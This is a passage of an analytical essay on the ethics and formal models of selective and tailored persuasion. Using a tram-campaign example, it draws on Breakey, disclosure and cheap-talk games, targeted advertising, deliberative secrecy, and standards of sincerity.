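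The model also helps us judge Mills's politician. If he picks three facts because they concern jobs, and would have mentioned them even if they had hurt his case, his audience can treat them much like a random sample. The audience should be much less impressed if he picks them because they help his case. Either way of choosing can produce the same speech, so it is hard to tell from one speech whether he deserves Mills's excuse.

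The listener also needs to know how many facts the persuader had to choose from. Three picked facts would bring his confidence to 79% if she had only five, but to just over 50% if she had twenty, because she could then nearly always find three that suit her. A real listener seldom knows the number. Real facts also differ in importance, and one that the persuader leaves out, like Ana's tax, may matter more than everything she mentions.

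### Leaving out evidence that might mislead

So far the persuader has left out facts because they would weaken her case. But she might also leave one out because she thinks the listener would misunderstand it. In Breakey's example, two people are discussing abortion. One is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that the other would probably count against her view. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she avoids mentioning them. If she is trying to persuade him, and he has no compelling reason to expect the omission, this is rational manipulation in Breakey's sense.

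Hiding the fact in small print so that he won't notice it also counts. Leaving out something she knows he already knows doesn't count, because he can bring it up himself. Skipping a red herring just to keep the discussion on track doesn't count either, because she isn't doing it to win.

Breakey's first objection to rational manipulation is that the listener hasn't consented to it. Persuaders usually present themselves as giving a full and frank case, because this makes them more convincing. The listener wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, so the persuader can't assume he would agree to her withholding some of it. Breakey says the persuader's method fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the listener understands what she is doing and consents to it.

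The ten-fact example suggests that selected arguments can fail this test by degrees. If the persuader admits that she picked three favourable facts out of ten, the listener's confidence falls from 89% to 59%, which is still above the 50% he started with. Nine points of the increase therefore survive the admission, and the other thirty depend on his not knowing how she chose the facts. Breakey's persuader would find disclosure more awkward. She would have to tell the listener that she was withholding a particular fact because he would misunderstand it, and he would very likely ask what it was.

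Breakey also argues that the persuader fails to respect the listener's epistemic autonomy, because she lets her own judgement of the fact she left out replace his without telling him. Even if his new belief is true, it isn't secure, because he may come across the missing fact later and have no answer to it. He may then stop trusting her about other things. She also loses the chance to learn from him if the fact is more important than she thought.

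Breakey argues that even if the persuader reasons better than the listener, each person's reason is there to run that person's own life, which includes choosing what to learn and from whom. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij objects that in the cases where anyone would consider interfering, such as drug trials and jury verdicts, people want true beliefs only as a means to something else, so interfering takes away nothing they value for its own sake. Breakey answers that whether it does depends on what those people value, and most people do value thinking things through. Jurors may be an exception, because they mainly want to reach the right verdict and would accept rules that help them do so.

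Most of Breakey's exceptions depend on what the listener expects. They cover jurors, people dealing with known advocates, and anyone in a blazing row, who can see that the other person isn't there to help. They also cover a scientist who leaves out pseudoscience, since no one expects her to bring it up. In the case of the ten facts, these listeners know roughly how the speaker chose, so they can stop at 59%. A speaker who is short of time is excused for a different reason, which is that she isn't leaving anything out in order to win.

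Some roles create conflicting expectations about which reasons the listener will hear. A doctor might reasonably give only medical evidence when recommending a treatment, but she also needs informed consent, so the patient may expect her to raise anything he would find relevant. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect him to advise you as a friend and not as a salesman. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible in both cases.

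The exception for known advocates seems to apply to Mills's politician, but it may not cover everything he does. Voters who expect him to praise his jobs plan without dwelling on its cost may not expect him to have another plan that they would hate. Knowing that he presents his plans one-sidedly is little help to them if they don't know the other plan exists.

The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists should sometimes leave out evidence they sincerely think misleading. In the "climategate" affair, openness about how climate scientists worked made some people doubt that the planet was warming. John holds that the public has a false, idealised picture of science and mistakes respectable practices, such as leaving out some data sets, for signs of fraud. He thinks that what experts tell the public should ultimately depend on what helps people believe the truth. Breakey objects that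 this treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that experts would be doing it in secret, whereas a lawyer's special duties are public knowledge.

Another version of the ten facts shows that both sides have a point. Suppose that five are favourable and five seem unfavourable, so that the listener would stay at 50% if he heard them all. The persuader sincerely believes that two of the unfavourable ones have no bearing on the claim. She tells him only the other eight, and he moves to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If she is right about the two facts, 80% is where he should be, and hearing all ten would have left him too doubtful. If she is wrong, she has made him fairly confident of a claim he should hold at 50%. He can't tell which is the case, and she may not be a good judge of it either, because it is tempting to call a fact misleading when it counts against your own view. Breakey also points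 out that people who plan to correct others' thinking tend to overrate their own.

She could instead mention the two facts and explain why she thinks they don't matter. If her explanation is good, he will still get to 80% and be able to defend his view, and if it is bad, he has a chance to notice. This makes it hard to justify leaving the facts out when there is time to discuss them. John's argument is more persuasive when the explanation would take an hour or require a degree in statistics. But even then, she could say that there are objections she considers weak and that he is welcome to look them up. Breakey allows that leaving evidence out may be justified in rare emergencies, and often with children, whose autonomy needs less protection, though they should eventually learn to judge their teachers' choices for themselves.

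### When wary listeners can correct for selection

Economists study these situations as games in which a sender can't lie but can choose what to reveal, and the receiver knows this. In the simplest versions, the sender ends up unable to hide anything. Suppose sellers can prove at no cost how good their products are. Buyers take silence as a bad sign, so sellers with good products speak up. Silence then looks even worse, so sellers with middling products speak up too, and so on until only those with the worst products have nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. The listener who fell to 6% reasoned this way about the facts he hadn't heard.

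Unravelling stops if there isn't room to reveal everything, because silence may then just mean that the sender ran out of space. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a seller who can show a buyer only one of a product's two attributes. A ski resort, for example, might advertise either its family activities or its parties. A seller who knows nothing about the buyer can do no better than pick an attribute at random. If he has data on her tastes, he will show her the attribute she will like more.

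Suppose that each of the product's two attributes is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 to her, and that she could spend her money on something else worth 1. The advert shows her an attribute worth 0.6. If the seller picked it at random, the other is worth 0.5 on average, so the product is worth about 1.1 and she should buy it. If he picked it because she would like it more than the other, the other is worth between 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 on average, so the product is worth about 0.9 and she should not buy it. To make the right decision, she needs to know whether the seller knew her tastes, as well as what the advert says.

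If she does know, tailoring usually helps her. Hoffmann and colleagues show that for a wide range of common probability distributions, wary buyers make better choices on average when sellers tailor which attribute they show. A wary buyer learns something about both attributes, because she can infer that the hidden one is no better than the one she sees. In the example above, she can expect a value of 1.125 if the seller picks at random, about 1.148 if he tailors and she allows for it, and 1.125 if he tailors and she doesn't realise. In the last case, she makes some bad purchases she would otherwise have avoided, but also some good ones she would otherwise have missed. With other distributions, unwary buyers can gain or lose.

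This is a serious argument for tailoring, and it has the odd implication that privacy laws can hurt wary buyers. Tailoring can leave sellers worse off once buyers allow for selection, but each seller is still tempted to do it in secret. A law that makes sellers ask for consent can help them commit to not tailoring, and wary buyers then lose the benefit of tailoring. Hoffmann and colleagues find that such laws help buyers when competition is weak or lopsided, buyers are unwary, and sellers can charge each person a different price.

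Their wary buyer, however, knows that there are two attributes, what each might be worth, and how the seller chose between them. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, considers a listener who doesn't know how many arguments there are. For instance, an investor consulting a financial adviser may not realise that some investments come with tax breaks. The adviser may be honest, in which case he tells her everything, or he may be biased towards one option. Even an honest adviser can't prove that he has left nothing out.

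In Dziuda's model, a biased adviser usually includes some arguments against the option he favours. Leaving them out would give him away, because an honest adviser would hardly ever find that every argument pointed the same way. If the investor knows which option he might be biased towards, she can assume that she has heard all the arguments for it. Unless his report is very balanced, she should judge by the number of arguments for that option and disregard those against it. If she doesn't know which way he might lean, she can work it out from a long report, but she should ignore a short one. The more she knows about investing, the better she does. A biased adviser exaggerates more if she expects him to be honest.

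A leaflet that goes to a whole town can't suit everyone's tastes, so for any one reader its contents may be close to a random sample. A message tailored to that reader can look exactly the same. Suppose the listener in the ten-fact example thinks the persuader was equally likely to have picked three favourable facts for him or taken three at random. If all three are favourable, he should be only 64% confident. That is much closer to the 59% that would be right if he knew she had picked them than to the 89% that would be right if he knew she had taken them at random. This is because a persuader who picks can nearly always find three favourable facts, while one who takes them at random seldom gets three. The mere possibility of tailoring therefore removes most of the force of an honest speaker's argument, and she may be unable to prove that she didn't tailor it.

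Experiments suggest that real people do not correct for selective disclosure as well as the models require. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had informed senders choose verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and found that the theory's main qualitative predictions held. But in another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, receivers were less suspicious than senders expected. Senders who could disclose two attributes revealed more unfavourable information than senders who could disclose only one. They expected receivers to be suspicious of anything they held back, especially if they disclosed just one attribute, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

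Even listeners who correct perfectly for a speaker's choice of reasons can be harmed as a group. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, places policies on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, with the present policy at 0. In one example, left-wing voters would most like a policy at −0.2 and right-wing voters one at 0.4. A challenger needs votes from both groups to win. Right-wing voters prefer the present policy to any move left, and left-wing voters prefer it to any move right, so he would lose if everyone knew his policy. He also can't win by sending everyone the same vague message, because no shared belief about his policy would satisfy both groups.

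But he can send each group a different message. He tells the left-wing voters that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and the right-wing voters that it is between −0.4 and 0.8, each only when it is true. Each group prefers two thirds of its range to the present policy. The possible gains just balance the possible losses, so both groups are willing to vote for him. If every policy on the line is equally likely to be his, he wins 30% of the time instead of never.

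These voters know that he chooses his words to win, and they correctly allow for it. Yet whenever he wins with a new policy, at least one group has voted for something it likes less than the present one. Titova finds that he would lose his advantage if all the adverts were public. He would also lose it if his opponent could target voters equally well, because the two campaigns would then end up revealing everything.

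## What is lost when listeners cannot compare

Titova's challenger could win over even wary voters because neither group saw what the other was sent. Keeping listeners apart can therefore do harm beyond the harm a speaker does by leaving things out.

To isolate that harm, we can compare two versions of the case in which Ana says and leaves out the same things as before, and only what happens afterwards differs. In one, the three neighbours never mention her visits to each other. In the other, they meet at the bus stop the next morning and repeat everything she told them.

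Telling people conflicting stories can work very well as long as they don't compare them, but if they do, they can discover the conflict. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo 2019) describes a candidate who needs only a bare majority. Suppose voters initially think there is a 40% chance that she is competent, and will back her if they come to think it more likely than not. If she is competent, she tells everyone so. If she isn't, she tells the same thing to a random half of the voters plus one, and admits the truth to the rest. A voter who hears that she is competent knows it may be a lie, but he would always hear it if it were true and only about half the time if it were false. The odds that she is competent are therefore about 40 to 30, or 57%, so he votes for her. She wins whether or not she is competent. But if she isn't, and ten voters compare what they heard, the chance that all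 ten heard the lie is only about one in a thousand.

Ana can't be exposed this way, because true statements can't contradict each other. When all the arguments are sound, the neighbours can gain three other things by talking.

Listeners who compare what she told them can learn facts that she told only to someone else. Some of these facts may count against the tram for the person who now hears them. For example, the crowd at the stop that brings the shopkeeper customers also makes noise for whoever lives next door, and anyone who hears about free travel for pensioners may ask who is paying for it.

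They may also find someone who can object. Ana told nobody about the tax, so the neighbours can't discover it by pooling what she said. One of them has to know already. Suppose each person in the town has a 5% chance of knowing. If she visits fifty people separately, two or three of them will know on average, and the others will learn nothing from them. If she speaks to all fifty together, there is a 92% chance that at least one person knows and can tell everyone else. With only three listeners, the chance is 14%, so a small meeting gives much less protection.

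Finally, they can go back to Ana and ask her to explain herself. If she expects this, she may mention the tax from the start, so the neighbours could benefit from being able to compare notes even if they never do.

### Pooling the ten facts

A listener who heard three favourable facts out of ten, and knew that the persuader had picked them, could be 59% confident of the persuader's claim. Now suppose the persuader visits three listeners separately and gives each of them three favourable facts, so that each is 59% confident. The listeners then meet and find that they have heard only four different facts between them.

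Suppose they know that she spreads different facts as widely as she can. She had nine chances to mention a favourable fact, so she would have mentioned a fifth favourable fact if she had one. Four of the ten facts must therefore be favourable and the other six unfavourable. Doubling the odds four times and halving them six times gives 1 to 4, so their confidence should fall to 20%, even though they have been told no unfavourable facts.

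They would have reached very different conclusions if they had found more facts:

| Different facts they find | Odds that the claim is true | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Four | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Five | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Six | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Seven | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Eight | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Nine | About 290 to 1 | 99.7% |

The last row covers two possibilities, since a persuader with ten favourable facts would also have room for only nine.

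A persuader with six or more favourable facts wants her listeners to compare notes, because they will then end up at 80% or higher instead of 59%. So if she could easily bring them together and chooses not to, they can infer that she has at most five, which puts them at 25%. But a persuader with exactly five should let them compare too, because comparing would put them at 50%. Those who still refuse must have three or four, which puts the listeners at 13%. A persuader with four would do better to let them compare, which would put them at 20%. Only a persuader with three has nothing to gain from comparison. This is unravelling again, so avoiding comparison can itself be evidence of a weak case.

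The evidence is weaker in real life. Ana may visit people at home because she can't afford a hall, or because they don't come to meetings. Her neighbours learn little from her coming to the door, but much more if she asks them not to repeat what she said.

The fall to 20% also depends on her spreading her facts widely, which someone who tailors her arguments may not do. If all three listeners care about their health, she might tell them all about the air even if she had nine other favourable facts. If the overlap is no evidence of how many other favourable facts she had, they learn only that at least four of the ten are favourable, and their confidence should rise from 59% to 69% instead of falling to 20%.

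According to an essay in Phenomenal World, Bernie Sanders's campaign chose to use the same arguments with everyone rather than tailor its messages, which helped it seem credible and authentic. The essay warns that voters who suspect their neighbours are hearing something different may stop trusting what they hear.

### When a second audience makes a speaker honest

The ten-fact model assumes that listeners know the persuader's facts are true. Ana's neighbours don't know whether hers are, so the pensioner has to take her word that he will travel free. Whether he should believe her may depend on who else is listening.

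*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. In one example, a firm wants its lenders to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. The table gives made-up figures for how much the firm gains when its listeners believe the truth rather than the opposite. A negative number means the firm would do better by lying.

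| The firm's profits | Speaking to the lender | Speaking to the union | Speaking to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Low | −1 | 3 | 2 |

In private, the firm would tell the lender that its profits are high and the union that they are low, whether or not this was true, so both should ignore what it says. When it speaks to both together, the firm does better by telling the truth whatever its profits are, because a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it more with the other. Both can therefore believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest that it may also apply to a politician who speaks to liberals and conservatives together.

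A second audience can also have the opposite effect. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the student will read them. Suppose a professor likes to give employers accurate reports but hates disappointing students:

| The student | Writing to the employer alone | Telling the student | Writing a letter both will read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | −3 | −2 |
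| Strong | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In a confidential letter, the professor tells the truth about both strong and weak students. If the student will see the letter, the professor calls every student strong, and the employer learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Their other example is a summit where heads of state would only posture if everything they said were public.

In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together. But the model allows only two possible states of the world, and this result may not hold in more complicated situations. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) finds that with three types of speaker, listeners can sometimes learn something in private when no public statement would be credible. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) tests games of this kind in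 a laboratory and finds clear evidence that adding another audience changes communication between a sender and a receiver.

The model suggests that privacy can also hurt honest speakers. If Ana's claim about free travel is true but the pensioner can't check it, he has less reason to believe it in his kitchen than at a meeting where she would lose other people's support by lying. But if others at the meeting would punish her for telling the truth, he may do better to ask her in private.

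Farrell and Gibbons end by asking, without answering, what you should infer when someone tells you in private what he could have told you in public. He may be avoiding people who would keep him honest, like the firm, or people who would make honesty too damaging for him, like the professor. He may also want to keep everyone uncertain. In another of their examples, a boss must promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. Both will stay if each thinks he has a good chance, but if the boss announces the winner, the loser will leave. The boss may refuse to discuss the promotion in public and be happy to encourage each employee in private, although neither should take any notice of the encouragement.

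### What a seller gains from private messages

In Bayesian persuasion, the listeners know even more about the sender's methods. Before she learns the truth, the sender commits to a rule for which message to send in each situation, and the listeners know the rule. A prosecutor does something like this by choosing which tests to order before seeing the results. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, work out the best rules for a sender who can give each listener a separate message.

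*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example with three buyers and a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A trusting buyer will buy it if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. A cautious buyer has to be two-thirds sure, and a sceptic 99.9% sure.

The seller could persuade them with true results from three tests. Every product passes the easy test. Good products also always pass the moderate and hard tests, while bad products pass the moderate test half the time and the hard test about once in a thousand times. A bad product that passes a harder test always passes the easier ones. The seller shows the trusting buyer the easy test, the cautious buyer the moderate test and the sceptic the hard test. Each test is just hard enough that a pass convinces the buyer who sees it. For example, good products pass the moderate test twice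 as often as bad ones, so a pass makes the cautious buyer exactly two-thirds sure that the product is good. All three buyers buy a good product, and on average 1.5 of them buy a bad one, which makes 2.25 sales per product overall.

If the seller has to show everyone the same result, she must choose between a hard test that can convince the sceptic and a moderate one that can convince only the other two. With the hard test, she sells three units of a good product and almost none of a bad one. With the moderate test, she sells two units of every good product and of half the bad ones. She averages about 1.5 sales either way, so private messages bring her 50% more sales.

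The extra sales come at the buyers' expense. When results are private, the cautious buyer is only just confident enough to buy, so on average the test makes him no better off than if he had never seen it. If he saw the sceptic's result instead, he would almost never buy a bad product. A demanding listener can protect the others, even if he says nothing, when the speaker has to convince them all with the same evidence.

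The sceptic can also protect the other buyers by showing them his message. If it reveals that the product failed the hard test, they know that it is bad and refuse to buy it. Average sales of a bad product fall from 1.5 to 0.003. Haghtalab and colleagues also count production costs, and find that the seller's payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002. But if only the trusting buyer shares his result, the others learn nothing, because every product passes the easy test. Listeners may therefore gain very little from comparing messages only with people as easily persuaded as themselves.

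A seller who expects a leak can sometimes withhold her recommendation even when the product is good, so that a missing recommendation no longer proves that the product is bad. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a scheme like this still works after any one buyer's message leaks, but it earns her only about 0.22 from a bad product. In some larger cases, private messages lose their whole advantage if each listener might see a number of leaked messages that grows only logarithmically with the size of the audience. A few friends who share their messages could then protect each other almost as well as a public announcement would.

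Private messages don't always help the sender. If all three buyers were equally cautious and the seller cared only about how many units she sold, a single public test would do just as well. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, Wang (2015) finds that when a committee decides collectively, a biased sender does no better in private than in public, and the members are sometimes better off in private. But when some listeners are harder to convince than others, a sender may gain a lot by separating them. Haghtalab and colleagues note that US courts forbid prosecutors from communicating privately with individual jurors.

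### Adverts that nobody else sees

Targeted advertising separates people on a much larger scale. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast printed newspapers with their websites. Everyone who reads a printed newspaper sees the same adverts and knows that the other readers do too, but two people who open its website may see different adverts, and neither knows what the other sees. They call this lack of shared context epistemic fragmentation. It differs from a filter bubble, in which a person sees too narrow a range of views, because someone could see a wide variety of adverts and still not know what anyone else was seeing.

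Fragmentation matters because the people who complain about an advert are often not the people it might harm. A financial adviser may report a fraudulent tax scheme that would never have fooled her, and a teacher may report an advert that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies. They can do this only if they see the adverts. Milano gives the example of a 2015 London Underground campaign in which posters of a model in a bikini asked passengers whether they were "beach body ready". Hundreds of thousands of people probably saw the posters, and 378 complained to the regulator. Others may have started to question the message when they saw a defaced poster. If the company had shown the advert only to the people who liked it most, perhaps nobody would have complained.

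Some of these harms don't require a false or offensive advert. An honest advert for a well-paid job can still be unfair if women never see it. Neither the women who miss it nor the men who see it can tell that this is happening unless they compare screens. Checking the advert for accuracy wouldn't reveal the omission, because the problem is who was shown it.

People may also need to compare experiences to understand what is happening to them. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl discuss Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before there was a name for it. She came to understand her experience after speaking to Lin Farley at Cornell University. Farley's students had been discussing unwanted sexual advances in a seminar, and by comparing their experiences they arrived at the term "sexual harassment". Milano and Prunkl worry that people who each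 see a different version of the internet will find it harder to notice that they share a problem.

Regulators have tried to help by telling people more about why they see particular adverts and giving them more control. Milano and colleagues doubt this will work. A person can't tell from an explanation of her own adverts that other people are seeing better jobs or lower prices. Someone with a gambling problem may enjoy gambling adverts and see no reason to object. It is also odd to tell people that targeting saves them from sorting through adverts, and then ask them to watch out for the targeting.

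The other common approach is for platforms and regulators to look for harmful adverts themselves. The UK's advertising regulator, for example, has used fake profiles of children to see what adverts children receive. But there are far too many adverts for people to inspect, and software is poor at judging whether an advert suits its audience. To find out who is missing out on something, a regulator would need to know which groups to check and what each of them sees. Getting this information is expensive and raises its own privacy concerns. Ideas of what is harmful also change, often because people object to something the authorities had accepted.

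Milano and colleagues therefore propose a "civic model", in which ordinary people and organisations can see some of what others see and help to police it. They suggest four ways to move towards it:

- Regulators could allow only broad categories of targeting, or require advertisers to include some people outside the target group.
- They could limit the share of adverts that platforms target, so that people see the rest in a common setting.
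- They could ban targeted advertising altogether.
- They could support tools that rebuild a public forum, such as a project by the news organisation The Markup that planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that records their adverts.

None of these would be enough alone, and Milano and colleagues would keep an independent regulator to set and enforce rules. Even a complete ban would leave people divided if they each saw different articles beside the adverts. Facebook moved to shut down The Markup's project, citing privacy.

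Milano and colleagues' remedy suits a targeted campaign like Peter's. If he had to publish every advert along with its chosen audience, most voters would never look, but journalists and his opponents would, and they could tell everyone else. The remedy would mainly help by bringing in people able to object. The town also needs such people to find out about Ana's tax. The tax would not appear in a public archive of everything she said, but a No campaigner who read the archive would notice the omission.

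### In defence of closed doors

Publicity has costs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) collects arguments that people often reason better when outsiders can't hear them. James Madison defended the secrecy of the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution by arguing that delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to stick to it, while in secret they could change their minds when they heard a good argument. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage studied central banks and found that publicity made experts who were concerned about their careers less likely to voice dissent, for example when a respected colleague had already spoken.

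The political theorist Simone Chambers adds that an audience can make arguments worse. Speakers in public have to give reasons that many different people can accept, which is good in itself, but they may then choose what Chambers calls "plebiscitary" reasons, which are shallow or manipulative and please the crowd. At a public meeting, Ana might drop the point about asthma, which matters a great deal to a few people, and talk about making the town proud. The neighbour with asthma would then hear a worse argument than he heard at home.

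Jon Elster describes an effect of speaking in public that he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who want something for selfish reasons can't easily say so in front of an audience, so they appeal to general principles. They then have to keep following those principles when it no longer suits them, or they look opportunistic. In time they may come to believe what they say. The evidence for this is mixed. Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private, and Nina Eliasoph found something similar among activists.

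Elster recommends that committees drafting a constitution meet in secret and that the full assembly then debate in the open. Secrecy lets the committees have a serious discussion, and the open debate means that any deal they make has to survive public scrutiny. *Secret Government* (2021) goes further and argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, provided there is some outside check on them and the right people take part.

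These are good arguments for keeping the public out of some meetings, but they don't help Ana much. Madison's convention kept its discussions from outsiders, but the delegates heard each other. If one of them left something out, another could supply it, and nobody could tell the Virginians one thing and the New Yorkers another with both in the room. A delegate who visited the others one by one at their lodgings would have had the secrecy without most of the benefits.

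One-to-one conversation needs a different defence, and a good one is that the speaker can find out what each listener misunderstands and needs. The pensioner may not want to ask a basic question in front of two hundred people. At home, he can ask Ana whether free travel applies in the morning, and she can tell from what he says that he has confused the tram with the bus. He can also tell her that he can't walk as far as the stop, which might change her mind about whether the tram would be good for him. The man with asthma can discuss his lungs in private. A speaker at a public meeting has to guess what each listener has misunderstood, and most of what she says will be irrelevant to some of them.

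But the pensioner can ask only the questions that occur to him. If he doesn't know that the tram has to be paid for out of local taxes, he may never ask about them, whereas at a meeting he would benefit from everyone else's questions. Corrections also reach more people at a meeting. Suppose Ana has made an honest mistake about the age at which free travel begins. If someone points it out at a meeting, everyone hears, but if the last person she visits points it out, she has to go back to everyone else, and she may not bother.

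Most of the benefits of privacy require only that nobody else listens to the conversation while it is happening, while most of the harm comes from the listener being unable to check what he heard with other people afterwards. A medical consultation provides the benefits without this harm. The doctor must keep the patient's secrets, so the patient can ask embarrassing questions, but he is free to repeat everything to his family or get a second opinion. A stockbroker who gives a client a tip and asks him to keep it to himself puts the duty of secrecy on the client instead, and the client should wonder what the stockbroker's reasons are.

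How much a listener loses by being unable to compare also depends on what he is deciding. The pensioner is voting on something that will affect the whole town, so he will have to live with the result of Ana's other conversations as well as his own, and he has had no chance to answer what she said in them. If he were only deciding whether to buy a travel pass, and could look up the price and the timetable, it would hardly matter what she had told the shopkeeper.

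Ana could keep the advantages of talking to people at home by leaving each neighbour a list of all the arguments she is using on their street and sending a copy to the No campaign. She could still begin with asthma at one door and customers at the next. The neighbours would know what she had told the others, and someone with a reason to object could tell them about the tax.

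## What sincerity requires of someone who argues differently with each person

If Ana gave every neighbour a full list of her arguments, nobody could complain that she had hidden what she told the others. The neighbours might still doubt that she meant any of it, because someone who expresses concern about asthma at one door and shop takings at the next can seem not to care about either.

People who call a speaker insincere may mean that she doesn't believe her conclusion, that she doesn't believe her premises, that the reason she gives isn't the one that moves her, or that no reply would change her mind.

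### Four ways to mean it

These are separate complaints, because a speaker can meet any one of the four standards and fail the other three:

- **She believes only the conclusion.** An atheist who wants the tram tells a devout neighbour that God commands us to look after the earth. She thinks this premise is false, so it isn't what moves her, and she stopped listening to the tram's opponents long ago.
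- **She believes only the premises.** A publicist for the tram company truthfully tells people how quiet the trams are. She privately thinks the line is a waste of money, the quietness has never impressed her, and the company pays her to stick to her message.
- **The reason moves her, and that is all.** A nervous flyer tells her husband that they should take the train because the plane will crash. She knows that it almost certainly won't and that they ought to fly. The thought of a crash moves her anyway, and no statistics will change what she says.
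- **She is only open to losing.** A woman plays devil's advocate against a friend's plan for a café, arguing that coffee is going out of fashion and the café will fail. She believes none of this and it doesn't move her, but she will give way as soon as her friend has a good answer.

Ana believes that the town should build the tram and that pensioners will travel free. Suppose she is forty, so free travel for pensioners does nothing for her. She can still sincerely offer it to the pensioner as a reason to vote yes, just as someone without children can sincerely recommend a neighbourhood to a family because of its schools, if they think the schools are a good reason for the family. Ana has to think that free travel gives the pensioner a real reason to vote yes, and one about as strong as she implies. She would fail this standard if she knew that he never left the house.

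This defence works best for reasons that depend on the listener's own life, and less well when Ana argues that the tram would be good for the town as a whole. If she thinks its effect on the town's air is negligible, she can't sincerely tell one neighbour that it is a major benefit to the town just because he worries about air quality.

### Arguing from premises you reject

The atheist in the first example borrows a premise from her listener. Socrates famously did something similar. In Plato's *Gorgias*, he tells Polus, a young enthusiast for rhetoric, that he knows how to produce one witness for what he says, the person he is talking to, and that he ignores everyone else (474a). Polus holds that suffering injustice is worse than doing it, but he admits that doing it is more shameful. Socrates gets him to agree that whatever is more shameful must be either more painful or worse. Doing injustice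 is not more painful than suffering it, so it must be worse, which makes Polus a witness for the view he had been attacking.

Socrates' argument against Polus depends on what Polus happened to admit. Callicles wonders whether Socrates is serious or joking. He complains that Polus was too ashamed to say what he really thought, and that Socrates took advantage of this by switching between what is shameful by convention and what is bad by nature. Scholars still disagree about whether Socrates is sincere. Gregory Vlastos thought the refutation fails, since an act might be shameful because it is painful for others to contemplate, but he also held that Socrates never knowingly cheats when arguing in earnest. Others suspect that Socrates built the argument to work on Polus and knew it was otherwise weak.

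Socrates says he would be glad to have someone refute him. He also says that Polus and everyone else already believe that doing injustice is worse than suffering it. If he means this, he thinks he is drawing out what Polus believes, not borrowing a premise that he himself rejects. And although Socrates wanted only Polus as his witness, he questioned him in front of others, so Callicles heard the argument and could object to it.

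Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, gives rules for arguing openly from premises you don't hold. He wanted to know how people with very different religions and philosophies could share a democracy, and thought they should settle basic political questions using reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. But he also allowed what he called conjecture, which means arguing from what you take to be someone else's basic beliefs to show him that he can support a fair political order, despite what he might think. For example, a non-Muslim would be engaging in conjecture if he put Abdullahi An-Na'im's argument about Islam to a Muslim. An-Na'im, a legal scholar interpreting his own faith, argues that the fundamental message of Islam lies in Muhammad's earlier teachings at Mecca, not his later ones at Medina, and that Islam understood this way supports constitutional democracy.

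Rawls insists that conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers have to explain what they are trying to do and say that they don't assert the premises themselves. The atheist would have to tell her neighbour something like "I don't believe in God, but you do, and doesn't your faith ask you to look after the earth?" She would then be claiming only that people who believe God commands them to look after the earth have a reason to support the tram, and she can believe that wholeheartedly.

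*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman 2012) defends the practice against the objections that it is insincere, that it is cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to tell people what their own beliefs imply. The disclosure Rawls requires largely answers the first objection. As for authority, a devout listener may be unusually well placed to check the argument, since he probably knows his religion better than the outsider does. A teenager who knows little about the religion she grew up in is less able to check it. Candor helps less against the charge of cultural imperialism. If an outsider admits that she is interested in a faith only to make it more convenient for her politics, believers may resent her more for saying so.

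Borrowed premises raise a different problem from Ana's visits. A sound argument needs true premises, and the atheist thinks one of hers is false, so she can't consistently think her argument is sound. If she hides her disbelief, she is presenting as true something she believes to be false, and we don't need a theory of tailoring to explain why that is wrong. The hardest version of the charge concerns a speaker who has tailored her arguments and rightly believes they are all sound.

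### True reasons that are not your own

Some speakers believe everything they say but give reasons other than the ones that convinced them. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, described doing this in an interview published by 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2025, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*). He had publicly defended open-source AI, meaning systems that anyone can obtain and run, because he feared that AI companies would become too powerful compared with everyone else. In his public writing, he talked more about innovation and spreading the technology. He told Wiblin that "all that stuff is also true", but that he had been trying to say things that would make sense to people at the time.

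Ball believed his premises, and he believed his conclusion when he wrote it. He also told Wiblin that open source might turn out to be terrible, so he seems willing to lose the argument. He falls short only on the third standard, because the reasons he stressed weren't the ones that mattered most to him.

A reader might complain that this was still misleading. People usually assume that the reasons an author stresses are his own reasons for holding his position, and an author can foresee this. The assumption matters partly because we treat a well-informed person's conviction as evidence that his reasons are good. Suppose a friend keeps recommending a restaurant for its view, and you find out that she goes there because she likes one of the waiters. You will probably think less of the view, even though it hasn't changed.

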